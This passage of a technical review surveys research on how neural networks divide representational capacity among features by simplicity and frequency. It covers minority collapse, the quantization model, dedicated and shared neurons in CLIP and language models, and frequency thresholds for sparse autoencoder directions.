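Networks can also favor a simpler feature over a more useful one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one, which needs at least two layers. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and they varied how often the easy one did. In some cases the network suppressed the hard feature in favor of an easy one that predicted the label less well.

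Networks trained to classify images of colored, textured shapes showed a similar bias. They mainly represented color when color and shape both predicted the label perfectly, and mainly represented shape when shape and texture both did. Before any training, a linear readout could already recover color best and texture worst, so a feature can have an advantage that doesn't come from the training data.

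In these experiments, two features competed to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by giving each feature its own output. They made the features statistically independent and generally trained the network until it got every feature right in more than 95% of new examples. Then they measured what share of the activations' total variance each feature accounted for.

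In the simplest experiment, the easy feature was a copy of one input digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network computed both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

Learning order explained some of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A hard feature can also take more forms, because a network can compute it through different intermediate steps, so the researchers counted all the variance that came from any pattern of the four digits. By that measure, training on the hard feature first closed the gap and in some cases slightly reversed it, but a large gap remained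 when the hard feature was not trained first.

The prevalence experiment used two easy features and two hard ones. In each pair, one feature was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. Averaged over 32 runs, the rarer feature in each pair took up less variance than the common one, even though the network computed all four features correctly.

Part of that gap follows from the frequencies alone. A feature that is present in a fraction p of the examples and moves the activations by a distance d produces a variance of p(1 − p)d². This is 0.25d² for a feature in half of the examples and 0.09d² for one in a tenth. The test data had the same frequencies as the training data, so the common feature would produce 2.8 times as much variance even if the network moved its activations equally far for both. Only a larger ratio would mean that the network moves its activations a shorter distance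 for the rare feature.

The biases were not universal. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could produce a slight bias toward hard features when combined with Adam, a common optimization procedure. In one type of image network, shape accounted for more variance than color, although the network learned color first. Network width made little difference in the simple experiments, which is another reason to doubt that a shortage of dimensions caused the bias. *Representation biases* (2025) points to similar biases in larger models with more realistic training data.

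*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) also controlled how often features occurred, in toy networks that learned a series of tasks one after another. Sparser features overlapped more, as theory predicts, but they tended to have longer directions. This does not contradict the results on prevalence, because the experimenters changed the sparsity of all features at once, so the networks never had to learn a rare feature alongside much more common ones. The networks were most likely to forget features with short directions and a lot of overlap.

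### When rare classes lose their own directions

If the imbalance is large enough, rare categories can lose their separate directions. An image classifier has one direction per class in its last layer and picks the class whose direction best matches the activations. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analyzed a simplified version in which each image's activations can take any values, as long as the average squared lengths of the activations and of the class directions stay within set limits. When all classes are equally common, the best solution spreads their directions as far apart as possible, so with ten classes the cosine between any two directions is −1/9.

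Fang and colleagues then made some classes R times as common as the others. As R rose, the directions of the rare classes moved closer together, and at a finite value of R they merged into one, an effect the researchers call minority collapse. The classifier then gives all the rare classes the same probability whatever the image shows, so at best it can tell that an image belongs to one of them. This happens because the common classes account for almost all of the loss, so the loss is lowest when the limited total length is used to keep those classes apart. Fang and colleagues proved that the directions merge as R goes to infinity, and found the finite threshold by solving the model numerically.

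They found the same collapse in two standard types of image network, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and on pictures of clothing. Each collection had ten classes. They kept all 5,000 or 6,000 images in each of three, five or seven classes, and cut the number in each remaining class by a factor of R. The rare classes merged at close to the predicted value of R.

In another test, every rare class had five or six training images, and only the size of the common classes varied. When the common classes were 1,000 times as large, the networks did worse on new images from the rare classes. A concept's share of the training data can therefore matter, in addition to its absolute count.

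Minority collapse fits the threshold version of the claim, but it comes from a limit on vector length rather than a shortage of dimensions. The last layer of such a network usually has tens or hundreds of times as many dimensions as classes. In real networks, weight decay limits the length. Tighter limits lower the threshold for collapse, much as stronger weight decay made the toy networks of Liu and colleagues leave out rare features.

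### Learning skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply a threshold to everything a network learns. They assume that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, called quanta, such as a single fact or the ability to continue a numerical sequence. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful quanta first. If all quanta help equally whenever they apply, the most useful are those that apply most often.

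Suppose that the quantum at rank r applies to a share of the data proportional to r to the power −(1 + β). A network with the first n quanta still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs one of the others, and the total frequency of those is roughly proportional to n to the power −β. The model then makes separate predictions for parameters and data:

- If parameters are the bottleneck and every quantum needs the same number of them, twice as many parameters hold twice as many quanta. The avoidable loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −β.
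- If data are the bottleneck and the network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum, doubling n takes more than twice the data, because the additional quanta are rarer. The avoidable loss falls as the amount of data to the power −β/(1 + β).

With β = 0.4, for example, learning twice as many quanta takes twice the parameters but 2.6 times the data. Sudden gains on individual skills thus add up to the smooth improvement in overall loss that developers see. In the model, a quantum above the threshold takes up the same capacity however common it is, but this is an assumption of the derivation, not a finding.

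Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input named a subtask and contained 100 binary digits, and the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular digits was odd. The subtasks were equally difficult, but each used a different set of three digits and some appeared more often than others. With β = 0.4, the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. As the number of neurons or the amount of data increased, the networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency and each fairly abruptly. The order was noisier when the number of neurons varied, possibly because the random starting weights also influenced which subtasks a network learned. Among the experiments here, this is the clearest demonstration that frequency matters when difficulty is fixed.

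The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, the loss fell with model size at a rate that implies β = 0.083. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta in the smallest model by grouping 10,000 tokens by how similarly they would change its parameters. The group sizes fell with rank at a rate that implies β = 0.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. The two values are compatible only because this uncertainty is so large, so their agreement is weak evidence. Halving the avoidable loss would take about 18 times as many parameters if β = 0.24 and about 4,200 times as many if β = 0.083. The loss on most individual tokens also fell gradually over several model sizes. Either most tokens depend on many quanta or, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, learning may not be made up of discrete units.

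The model remains influential. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for how model size and the amount of unique data jointly limit the loss. But several later papers question whether networks learn skills in discrete steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model and concludes that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), useful internal features built up slowly before performance suddenly jumped. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, describes each skill as following its own S-shaped curve, like the two-layer weight above, so learning can look abrupt without being all-or-nothing. Liu and colleagues add that models with discrete skills behave like their networks with weak superposition, whereas real language models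 resemble those with strong superposition.

Frequency determines the order in which a network learns skills in both the Domino model and the quantization model, but the two models differ on pace. The Domino model, from *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), describes tasks with such unequal frequencies that a network learns one skill at a time. Each skill takes equally long, however rare it is, so the network finishes the tenth after ten times as long as the first. In the quantization model, learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, so with β = 0.4 the tenth skill takes 25 times as long as the first.

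A different objection is that some skills build on others. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the performance of language models from four families on 91 tasks during training. The tasks included copying a word, naming a country's capital and combinations such as translating a word and then reversing it. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than its parts.

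The order was similar (correlation 0.87) even for two models with very different training data, one mostly natural language and the other with much more code. If frequency alone determined the order, changing the data would probably have changed it more. But the experiment did not measure how often each task comes up in each corpus, and basic operations such as copying may be common in any corpus. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that Michaud's own later work also gives prerequisites a role, with broad training supplying the skills on which a narrower skill builds.

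### Taking capacity away

The reverse experiment is to train a network, remove some of its capacity and see what it loses. Pruning does this by deleting weights, often with almost no effect on overall accuracy, but that average can be misleading. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker and colleagues, 2019), pruned image networks became less accurate on less frequent cases and more sensitive to corrupted images. Heavy pruning also spread the damage much more unevenly than quantization, which here means storing numbers at lower precision.

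Lampinen and colleagues describe the affected images as rare exceptions within a category. An unusual picture of a common object may therefore be among the first things a network loses, and the object's frequency would not predict this loss. The result fits the idea that rare features have weaker representations, which fail with less damage. But the images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed were also harder for people to classify, so difficulty may explain some of the effect.

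### How the factors compare

A feature must be somewhat useful for a network to learn it. In the experiments of Benjamin and colleagues, a network did not learn a frequent feature that carried no information about the labels, and Hermann and Lampinen found that training on one feature partly suppressed irrelevant ones that were present from the start. Among features that are useful, simplicity has the best-documented effect. Simplicity can outweigh usefulness, and its effect persists to some extent when the harder feature has a head start.

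Frequency also has its own effect, both when difficulty is held equal and when total information is held equal. Learning order is best seen as one way that simplicity and frequency have their effects. Lampinen and colleagues gave the head start to a hard feature, not a rare one, so it is unclear how much of the frequency effect would remain if a rare feature were learned first.

Whether frequency or simplicity matters more depends on how much each varies. Frequencies differed by a factor of three in the experiment with equal information and by a factor of five in the one on prevalence, but they differ by factors of millions in a language model's training data. Copying a word is much simpler than doing arithmetic, so simplicity probably determines much of the order in which a model learns such tasks. The capitals of France and Tuvalu should differ much less in how simple they are to learn,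 so frequency should explain more of the difference between them.

A feature with a larger share of the variance does not necessarily matter more to the network. Lampinen and colleagues took a network that had learned both the easy and the hard feature and shifted its activations along the direction of one or the other. Either shift could reverse the network's output for that feature on every input without changing its output for the other, so the network relied on both. The hard feature needed the smaller shift. But when they kept only the two directions in which the activations varied most, accuracy on the easy feature did not drop, while accuracy on the hard one fell to chance.

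They expect a similar bias in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because high-variance features contribute most to the error that an SAE is trained to reduce. An SAE may therefore lack a direction for a rare feature that the model represents and uses.

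## How many neurons a concept gets

Some neurons in large models respond mainly to a single concept, and researchers were counting them well before sparse autoencoders came into use. These counts can help test whether capacity follows frequency, because if it does, common concepts should have more of these neurons. But the result depends heavily on what researchers count as a concept's own neuron.

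### Regions and people in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match internet images with their captions. They looked mostly at one late layer in the image half of a mid-sized version. Many neurons there responded to a subject in whatever form it appeared. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons, the researchers could interpret 76% as responding to one thing and 18% to several unrelated things.

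Some of the neurons were regional, responding to a region's place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and famous people, and often to its location on an unlabeled world map. To estimate how many there were, Goh and colleagues turned words into images and found the five words that activated each neuron most. For 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, all five were on a list of place names, nationalities and currencies.

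This rule misses neurons whose top words only suggest a region, such as "hockey" for a Canada neuron. The researchers therefore grouped neurons by how many of the five words were geographic and estimated what fraction of each group was regional. By this estimate, about 4% of the layer's neurons are regional, or as many as 8% under a looser definition. The count depends on the definition because many other neurons are partly regional, such as one for entrepreneurship that also responded to California.

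About 4% of the regional neurons were for Africa, which by the article's figures has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. If 64 neurons are 2.5% of the layer, the layer has 2,560 neurons, of which about 100 are regional and about four are for Africa. With so few, one neuron more or less would change Africa's share by about one percentage point.

Testing whether neurons follow frequency requires Africa's share of the place mentions in CLIP's training captions, rather than its share of population. Goh and colleagues do not report that figure. It was probably well below 15%, because the captions were in English and, in other image collections, the number of captions naming a country follows GDP much more closely than population. If it was around 4%, Africa's share of the neurons roughly matched its share of the mentions.

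CLIP models also had neurons for individual people. Which people got one varied from model to model, partly by chance, but seemed to correlate with how prevalent a person was in the data and how strongly people reacted to them. Goh and colleagues formed this impression by examining the models, and gave no counts or correlation coefficient. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues think that data from 2016 would probably have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton too. The effect of strong reactions makes sense if a concept's importance matters as well as its frequency, because a divisive person in a picture may influence the caption more than anything else in it.

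Goh and colleagues also give a counterexample to a simple link with frequency. Every model they examined had an Australia neuron, but not every model seemed to have one for the United Kingdom. They suggest that a country is less likely to get its own neuron if it belongs to a larger natural group. A Europe neuron can cover the UK, whereas Australia is both a country and a continent. Similarly, some models had several neurons for parts of Africa, while others had one for the whole continent.

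Some regions are instead split among several neurons. One CLIP model had neurons for the northern hemisphere, the United States and the US West Coast, and the general US neuron usually stayed inactive when a more specific one applied. A count of "United States" neurons therefore depends on whether it includes the West Coast neuron.

### Neurons that separate models share

Deciding what each neuron stands for takes time and judgment. Dravid and colleagues avoid the problem by looking for neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. If two models have developed the same neuron, it probably reflects something in the data instead of an accident of one training run. They call these Rosetta neurons and find them in three steps:

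1. Run both models on the same text, about ten million tokens from a public collection called the Pile. Because the models split text into tokens differently, activations are averaged over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share.
2. For every possible pair of neurons, one from each model, calculate the correlation between their activations across the text.
3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match.

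The third step removes one-sided matches. Suppose neuron A in the first model correlates most strongly with neuron B in the second, at 0.6, but B correlates most strongly with another neuron in the first model, C, at 0.8. This step removes the match between A and B, and keeps the one between B and C only if B is also C's closest match.

Dravid and colleagues compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Larger models shared more neurons, and the number followed a power law closely:

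shared neurons = c × (total neurons)ᵅ

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on which families were compared. Image models with up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range.

With an exponent of 0.6, a tenfold increase in neurons yields about four times as many shared neurons (10^0.6 ≈ 4). If two models with 100,000 neurons each share 5,000, two with a million each would share about 20,000, and the shared fraction would fall from 5% to 2%. An exponent of 0.5 would yield about 3.2 times as many shared neurons, and an exponent of 0.7 about 5 times as many.

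The pattern does not seem to come from the matching procedure. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with network size. Shuffling the text positions in one model, so that the correlations were between responses to different inputs, left only about 20 to 100 matches.

### A budget with a cutoff

To explain why the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the network, Dravid and colleagues propose a model in which features compete for clean neurons. They rank features by importance, and the feature at rank r has importance wᵣ ∝ r^(−β), where β > 1.

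Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ. Take the neuron that best singles out the feature, and divide the variance that the feature causes in it by the variance from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three-quarters of the neuron's variance. The network chooses the scores to maximize

Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm gives diminishing returns: cleaning up a noisy signal helps a lot, and cleaning up a clear one helps little. The budget follows from assuming that the total variance of the activations is at most proportional to N, and that every neuron has some fixed amount of noise.

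As in the allocation rule of Scherlis and colleagues, the marginal value must be the same for every feature that gets part of the budget. Here it is wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ), so 1 + sᵣ must be proportional to importance. This gives

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 beyond it

The cutoff r₀ is the rank at which the budget runs out. If β = 2 and the cutoff is at rank 10, the scores at ranks 1, 2, 5 and 10 are 99, 24, 3 and 0. The network may still represent features beyond the cutoff, but only mixed together across many neurons.

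In the model, a feature counts as having its own neuron, and as detectable in other networks, once its score reaches a fixed threshold above 1. Two features cannot both pass this threshold in the same neuron, because each would have to cause more of the variance than the other. With a threshold of 3, the first five features in the example qualify. Doubling that to ten requires moving the cutoff to rank 20, which takes about 4.3 times the budget. Most of the extra budget goes to features that already had a neuron, and the top feature's score rises from 99 to 399.

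The number of features with their own neuron grows as N to the power 1/β, so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67. A feature's isolation is almost proportional to its importance near the top of the ranking, but it has either one dedicated neuron or none.

The number of dedicated neurons grows slowly only if the top features can keep becoming purer without limit. If purity had a ceiling, as feature capacity does in the rule of Scherlis and colleagues, the top features could use only a limited part of the budget. The rest would go to features further down, and the number of dedicated neurons would eventually grow in proportion to N. There is some evidence that purity does keep rising. As language models got larger, the output weights of their shared neurons became more concentrated on small sets of tokens, while those of other neurons did not. In image models, GPT-5.4 classified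 a growing fraction of the shared neurons, and a shrinking fraction of the others, as responding to a single visual feature.

Dravid and colleagues did not measure β separately, however, and the model can produce any exponent between 0 and 1. They also ran a simulation, but built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial activations. The simulation therefore confirms that their matching procedure would detect such an allocation, but does not test whether real networks develop one.

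### Code and mathematics at a fixed share of the data

A more direct test of proportionality is to hold the training data fixed and change the model's size. The Pythia models allow this because they all trained on the same mixture of text and number of tokens. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that most activated each shared neuron, sorted them into five types of text, and divided each type's share of the passages by its share of the tokens. Code made up 12% of the tokens and mathematics 3%.

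Code and mathematics made up more of these passages in larger models, while general prose and conversation made up less. Code was 12% of the training data for every model, so the shares would have stayed the same if the number of neurons a concept gets were proportional to its frequency. The shift also appeared in the Qwen2.5 family, but not in random samples of neurons that had no match in another model.

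Moving the cutoff down the ranking can produce this shift. Suppose one of the ten most important features concerns code, and ten of the next thirty do. A network with its cutoff at rank 10 would devote 10% of its dedicated neurons to code. With the cutoff at rank 40, it would devote 27.5% (11 of 40) to code, even with the same data.

Frequency can still matter in this explanation, since it helps determine the ranking. The result is evidence against a fixed ratio between share of the data and share of the neurons. It concerns whole domains, each of which contains common and rare concepts, and the passages are only an indirect measure of how many neurons each domain has. The mathematics category is a single collection of generated exercises, whose regular format may make its features unusually useful for prediction.

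A shared neuron can be very narrow. Dravid and colleagues used one from a Pythia model to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in six programming languages. JavaScript made up about 6% of the collection. They compared the functions that activated the neuron most with the true JavaScript functions, and the neuron scored 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Another neuron in the same layer also seemed to respond to JavaScript but had no match in the other model. It scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. Someone labeling neurons by the passages that activate them most could have counted both as JavaScript neurons.

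### Neurons for cultures

Counting neurons for cultures raises the same problem of definition. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) studied three models that answer questions about images. The questions covered 25 cultural groups, mostly defined by a country and a language, and were all in English to reduce the effect of language ability. For each neuron, they found the culture for which it was active most often and measured the gap to the runner-up. They then switched off the 1% of neurons with the largest gaps for a given culture.

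In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this lowered accuracy by an average of 5.5 percentage points on questions about the same culture and 0.6 on questions about other cultures. Switching off a random 1% of neurons lowered it by 0.2. The drops were similar in Pangea-7B, at 4.3 and 0.7 points, but much closer together in the third model, LLaVA, at 1.4 and 0.6. At least two of the models therefore rely on some neurons more for one culture than for others.

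The method selects the same number of neurons for every culture, about 5,300 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it can't show how many neurons each culture has. The intact model's accuracy on the test questions still ranged from 40% for the Breton questions about France to 74% for Singapore. It was 42% for Japan and 67% for Sri Lanka, although Japan is probably much more common in the training data. The questions differ between cultures, so some of these gaps may be due to difficulty.

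In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) ran text from six cultures through four language models, with about the same amount of text for each culture. They then selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on one or a few cultures, so the number of neurons per culture could vary. Persian and Danish culture had more of these neurons than English-speaking culture, even though English is much more common in training data. They suggest, in line with earlier work on language-specific neurons, that multilingual models give more capacity to underrepresented languages.

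If so, capacity would fall as frequency rises. But a simpler explanation is that the method favors neurons that are active almost exclusively for one culture. Suppose one neuron is active on 30% of English tokens and 20% of every other culture's tokens, while another is active on 5% of Danish tokens and almost no others. The method selects only the second, although the first contributes more to processing English than the second does to processing Danish. Much of what a model learns from English text is probably useful for other languages and cultures too, so few neurons would be exclusive to English.

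A concept can also score low because it shares neurons with related concepts, as the UK may do with the rest of Europe in CLIP. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods that look for neurons specific to one language miss Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, because 93% of the neurons it uses for Chinese also serve one or two other languages, most often Japanese.

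These results are evidence against a simple rule that cultures that appear more often in the training data have more exclusive neurons. They are much weaker evidence about total capacity, because neither method counts the capacity a culture gets from neurons it shares with others.

### Neurons for rare tokens

A small group of neurons has an unusually large effect on how well a model predicts rare tokens. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced the activation of one neuron at a time in the last layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models with its average value, and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. They counted a token as rare if it was in the bottom 15% by frequency, after excluding extremely rare tokens, which behaved erratically.

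When the researchers ranked the neurons by effect, the effects of most of the influential ones followed a power law, but the top 1% or so had larger effects than the power law predicts. Common tokens had no such group. In an earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), the same researchers found that the group made up 1.7% of the last-layer neurons in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The group was absent early in training and formed gradually.

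These neurons do not form a separate module for rare tokens. Rare and common tokens reached them through similar patterns of attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. The neurons tended to be active together more than randomly chosen ones did. Liu, Wang and Li also conclude that the neurons don't form distinct clusters, but the evidence is weaker. In all five models they tested, the rare-token neurons were more clustered than random ones, although the difference was statistically significant in only one.

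The whole group of neurons serves a large set of rare tokens, so the finding does not establish that rare tokens get extra capacity or that any one of them has a neuron to itself. The experiments also measured the size of the change in loss regardless of its direction, and some of the neurons make rare tokens less likely. Other researchers had already found neurons that adjust a token's score according to its frequency. Such a neuron could have a large effect on a rare word without carrying any information about its meaning.

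### What a missing neuron means

Goh and colleagues warn that a model may represent a concept well even if the concept has no neuron of its own. The vast majority of people that CLIP recognizes have no dedicated neuron, and the model represents them with combinations of neurons. For example, the Trump neuron also responds to Mike Pence, though more weakly, and helps to represent him. Similarly, a small number of Africa neurons does not imply that CLIP fails to represent individual African countries.

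A small set of neurons can represent many concepts in combination, since 100 neurons contain 161,700 different sets of three. Goh and colleagues built a simple classifier for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet that used an average of only three CLIP neurons per category. Its top five guesses included the correct category for 56.4% of images, compared with 0.5% by chance.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, tested recognition directly. They gave CLIP several pictures of a person and a long list of possible names, and used the names it chose to infer whether the person was in its training data. They identified people from the training data with very high accuracy, which means that CLIP had linked names to faces. They did not look for neurons dedicated to individual people, but if most of the people CLIP recognizes lack such a neuron, many of these links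 probably don't depend on one.

Dedicated neurons matter for some concepts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven language models for neurons dedicated to 200 well-known people, places and other entities. For each entity, they chose the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across differently worded prompts. They reversed and amplified its activation to see what the model could no longer recall.

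In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, this selectively damaged recall for 131 of the 200 entities. Doing this to the Barack Obama neuron reduced a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at almost 1. Activating a neuron could also supply missing knowledge. The researchers took questions that the model could normally answer and replaced the entity's name with an X. Activating the right neuron brought the correct answer into the model's top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% for the wrong neuron.

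Even so, the method found no such neuron for 69 of these popular entities. Either Qwen2.5-7B represents them in a more distributed way or the method missed their neurons. Because the researchers chose only popular entities, the experiment cannot show whether the proportion falls for rarer ones.

Having a neuron doesn't guarantee a good representation either. For the 131 entities that passed the test, Yona and colleagues asked the model 262 questions that included the entity's name. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for only 109 questions (42%). A neuron may let the model identify an entity that it has stored few facts about.

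*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B's accuracy on English questions about different cultures had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of key neurons the questions activated, including neurons that respond to several cultures. The number of neurons a model uses for a concept may therefore be a better guide to how well it represents the concept than the number that respond only to that concept. However, a correlation cannot show that using more neurons improves the answers.

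## Which concepts get a direction in a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can also count the directions in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. In Claude 3 Sonnet, common concepts are much more likely than rare ones to have an SAE direction of their own. But the SAE's own training data and loss could produce this pattern even if the model gave every concept equal capacity.

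### The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They picked concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and a wide range of frequencies. To decide whether a dictionary had a direction for a concept, they:

1. gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept's name, and noted the five SAE directions that were most active on the last token;
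2. had Sonnet write an explanation of what activates each of the five;
3. asked a human rater whether any of the explanations singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing.

A feature had to be fairly specific to a concept to count as representing it. For Richard Feynman, a feature described as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while one described as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass. The researchers estimated frequency by counting how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

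The chance of finding a direction rose with the logarithm of frequency along an S-shaped curve. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a direction, and those that appeared rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. The threshold frequency, at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a direction, was similar in all four categories. In each of the three dictionaries, it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features.

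| Directions in the dictionary | Never active | Alive features | One divided by alive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | one mention in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | one mention in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | one mention in 12 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive features in the dictionary, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. If the pattern continues, a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is more than 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If only 35% of the directions were alive, as in that dictionary, it would need nearly three billion directions in total.

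The compute needed to train an SAE grows even faster than its dictionary. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, 80 times as many alive features also require about 80 times as much data. Training compute is proportional to the number of directions times the amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of more than 6,000. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding every feature in Sonnet would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

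### Knowledge without a direction

About 40% of London's 32 boroughs had no direction in the largest dictionary. Sonnet could still list every borough, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, so it represents the boroughs without directions in some form.

A combination of broader directions may identify a borough that has no direction of its own, as in the New York City example. Information about the missing boroughs may also be in the variance in the activations that the SAE left unexplained, which was up to 35%. Templeton and colleagues examined only the middle layer, and Sonnet may represent some boroughs more clearly in other layers.

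The threshold is therefore not the point below which Sonnet fails to represent a concept. It could still reflect how much capacity Sonnet gives each concept, with common ones getting clearer directions that are easier for an SAE to find. Templeton and colleagues cannot tell whether it does, because the SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's. Concepts that were rare in one dataset were also rare in the other, so the S-curve could have come from either.

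*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an SAE had no direction for "purple underparts" in a collection of bird photographs, and attributes this to how few of the photographs show such birds. That explanation concerns the SAE's data and leaves open how well the image model itself represents purple underparts.

### Why an SAE favors common concepts whatever the model does

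Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as the problem of dividing N directions among the features in a model's activations. They assume that each direction serves only one feature and that different features do not overlap. The SAE's average loss is then

L = Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of directions it gets, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss it causes when it is active.

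In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present at strength 1. When a feature with no direction is present, the SAE misses it completely, which adds 1 to the loss. If the feature has one direction, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly and the loss includes only λ, a small penalty for the extra activity. The first direction reduces the average loss per token by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which feature i is active, and further directions don't reduce it any more. With λ = 0.1, a direction for a feature that is active on one token in 1,000 reduces the loss by 0.0009 per token, which is 1,000 times as much as a direction for a feature that is active on one token in a million. The best dictionary of N directions therefore has one for each of the N most frequent features.

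In this derivation, the model represents all features equally strongly and gives each its own space. The dictionary still has a sharp frequency cutoff, determined by the frequencies in the SAE's data. If concepts follow Zipf's law, the cutoff frequency is proportional to 1/N, as in Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues also speculate about this link to Zipf's law.

The model's own representation matters if features differ in strength. The error from missing a feature grows with the square of its strength, so if we ignore the sparsity penalty, giving a direction to a feature with frequency pᵢ and strength mᵢ reduces the expected error by about pᵢmᵢ². A feature that the model represents half as strongly would have to occur four times as often for a direction to reduce the error by the same amount. If Sonnet represents rare concepts more weakly, both their rarity and their weaker representation contribute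 to the S-curve, and we can't separate the two effects from the curve alone.

Experiments on artificial activations confirm that an SAE's bias toward frequent features can be large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues placed 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16, but their strengths all came from the same distribution. Each dictionary had 3,200 directions, enough for every feature. All four SAE designs they tested explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent.

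Three of the designs recovered almost nothing even when all features were equally common, so frequency was not the only obstacle. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when they were equally common and 43% when they were not, so the uneven frequencies probably account for most of its drop. The bias toward common features must have come from the SAE and its data, because no model had allocated capacity in this experiment.

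Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) measured the bias in a position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They created artificial data with ten groups of 80 features each, made some groups more common than others, and trained SAEs with only 80 directions. The number of directions a group received was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4. Under this relationship, if group frequencies follow Zipf's law, the most common group makes up 34% of the data and gets 47% of the directions, while the rarest makes up 3.4% and gets 1.9%.

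The exponent of 1.4 is above the 1 that proportionality would require, so an SAE can divide its directions even more unequally than the data. The exact value probably depends on the details of this setup. All ten groups contained the same number of features, so a researcher who estimated the number of features in each group by counting directions would wrongly infer large differences between groups.

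The cutoff also depends on how researchers train the SAE, so a concept can gain a direction even if the activations stay the same. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares several methods on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Changes meant to prevent inactive directions improved the recovery of features, including the rarest ones, and a new method, BeFOND, improved it further at every frequency.

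### Common concepts that take several directions

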